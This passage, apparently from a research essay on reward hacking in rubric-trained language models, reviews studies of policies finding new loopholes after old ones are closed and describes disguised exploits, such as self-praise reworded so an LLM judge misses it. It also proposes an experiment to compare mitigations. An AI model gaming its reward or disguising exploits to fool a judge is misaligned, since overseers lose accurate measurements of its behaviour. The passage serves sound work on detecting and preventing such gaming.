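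The policy kept finding other loopholes. In the historical environments, it rediscovered 61 per cent of the loopholes that regulators had later closed. The same model, given a growing list of rules but no training, found 43 per cent. Liu and colleagues conclude that new rules push the policy towards subtler loopholes and that the process does not settle down.

This shows that closing one loophole after another does not necessarily end exploitation. But the experiment strongly encourages the policy to replace blocked exploits with new ones, because it gives the policy every new rule and a bonus for beating the best result so far. A policy trained on a rubric is usually given neither the criteria nor such a bonus, so the same pattern may be much weaker.

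*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a more hopeful theoretical result. If the preference labels contain no errors and certain other conditions hold, repeatedly repairing the reward function leads to a policy at least as good as the reference policy once the trained policy stops changing. Language-model judges make many errors, so this guarantee does not cover CARE or similar methods.

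A disguised exploit would be especially hard to measure. Suppose a veto forbids claims that an answer is perfect, and the policy starts writing "each of your requirements has its own section above" instead. If the judge doesn't count this as a violation, the recorded violation rate falls to zero while the policy still influences the judge in the same way. A developer therefore needs someone other than the training judge to look for the behaviour.

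### A comparison that could decide

None of the three papers compares its method with the other two. A useful experiment would plant two biases in the same judge, whereas Wang and colleagues planted one at a time. One bias could favour an exploit that policies find early, such as a certain tone, and the other could favour an exploit they find late, such as self-praise. Each exploit should make the judge wrongly mark a few particular criteria as met. Adding a separate bonus to the reward instead would make the comparison unfair, because Rubric Dropout can only remove criteria.

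The developer could start four separate runs from the checkpoint where the first exploit appears, one with the original reward, one with a deduction for that exploit, one with a veto and one with Rubric Dropout. A fifth run would start from the beginning with rubrics repaired by RubricArmor. Each run should be repeated several times with the same judging budget and continue well past 460 steps, when self-praise emerged in Wang and colleagues' policy. An unbiased judge would grade the answers. People who don't know which method produced each answer would look for disguised versions of both exploits and count the honest answers that were penalised.

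If self-praise appears sooner after a penalty on tone than under the original reward, penalties speed up the replacement of one exploit by another. If it appears at the same time in both runs, the penalty has stopped one exploit without affecting the other. The unbiased grades at the end would then show whether stopping that exploit was worth the false alarms, and whether dropout or earlier repairs would have helped more for the same money.
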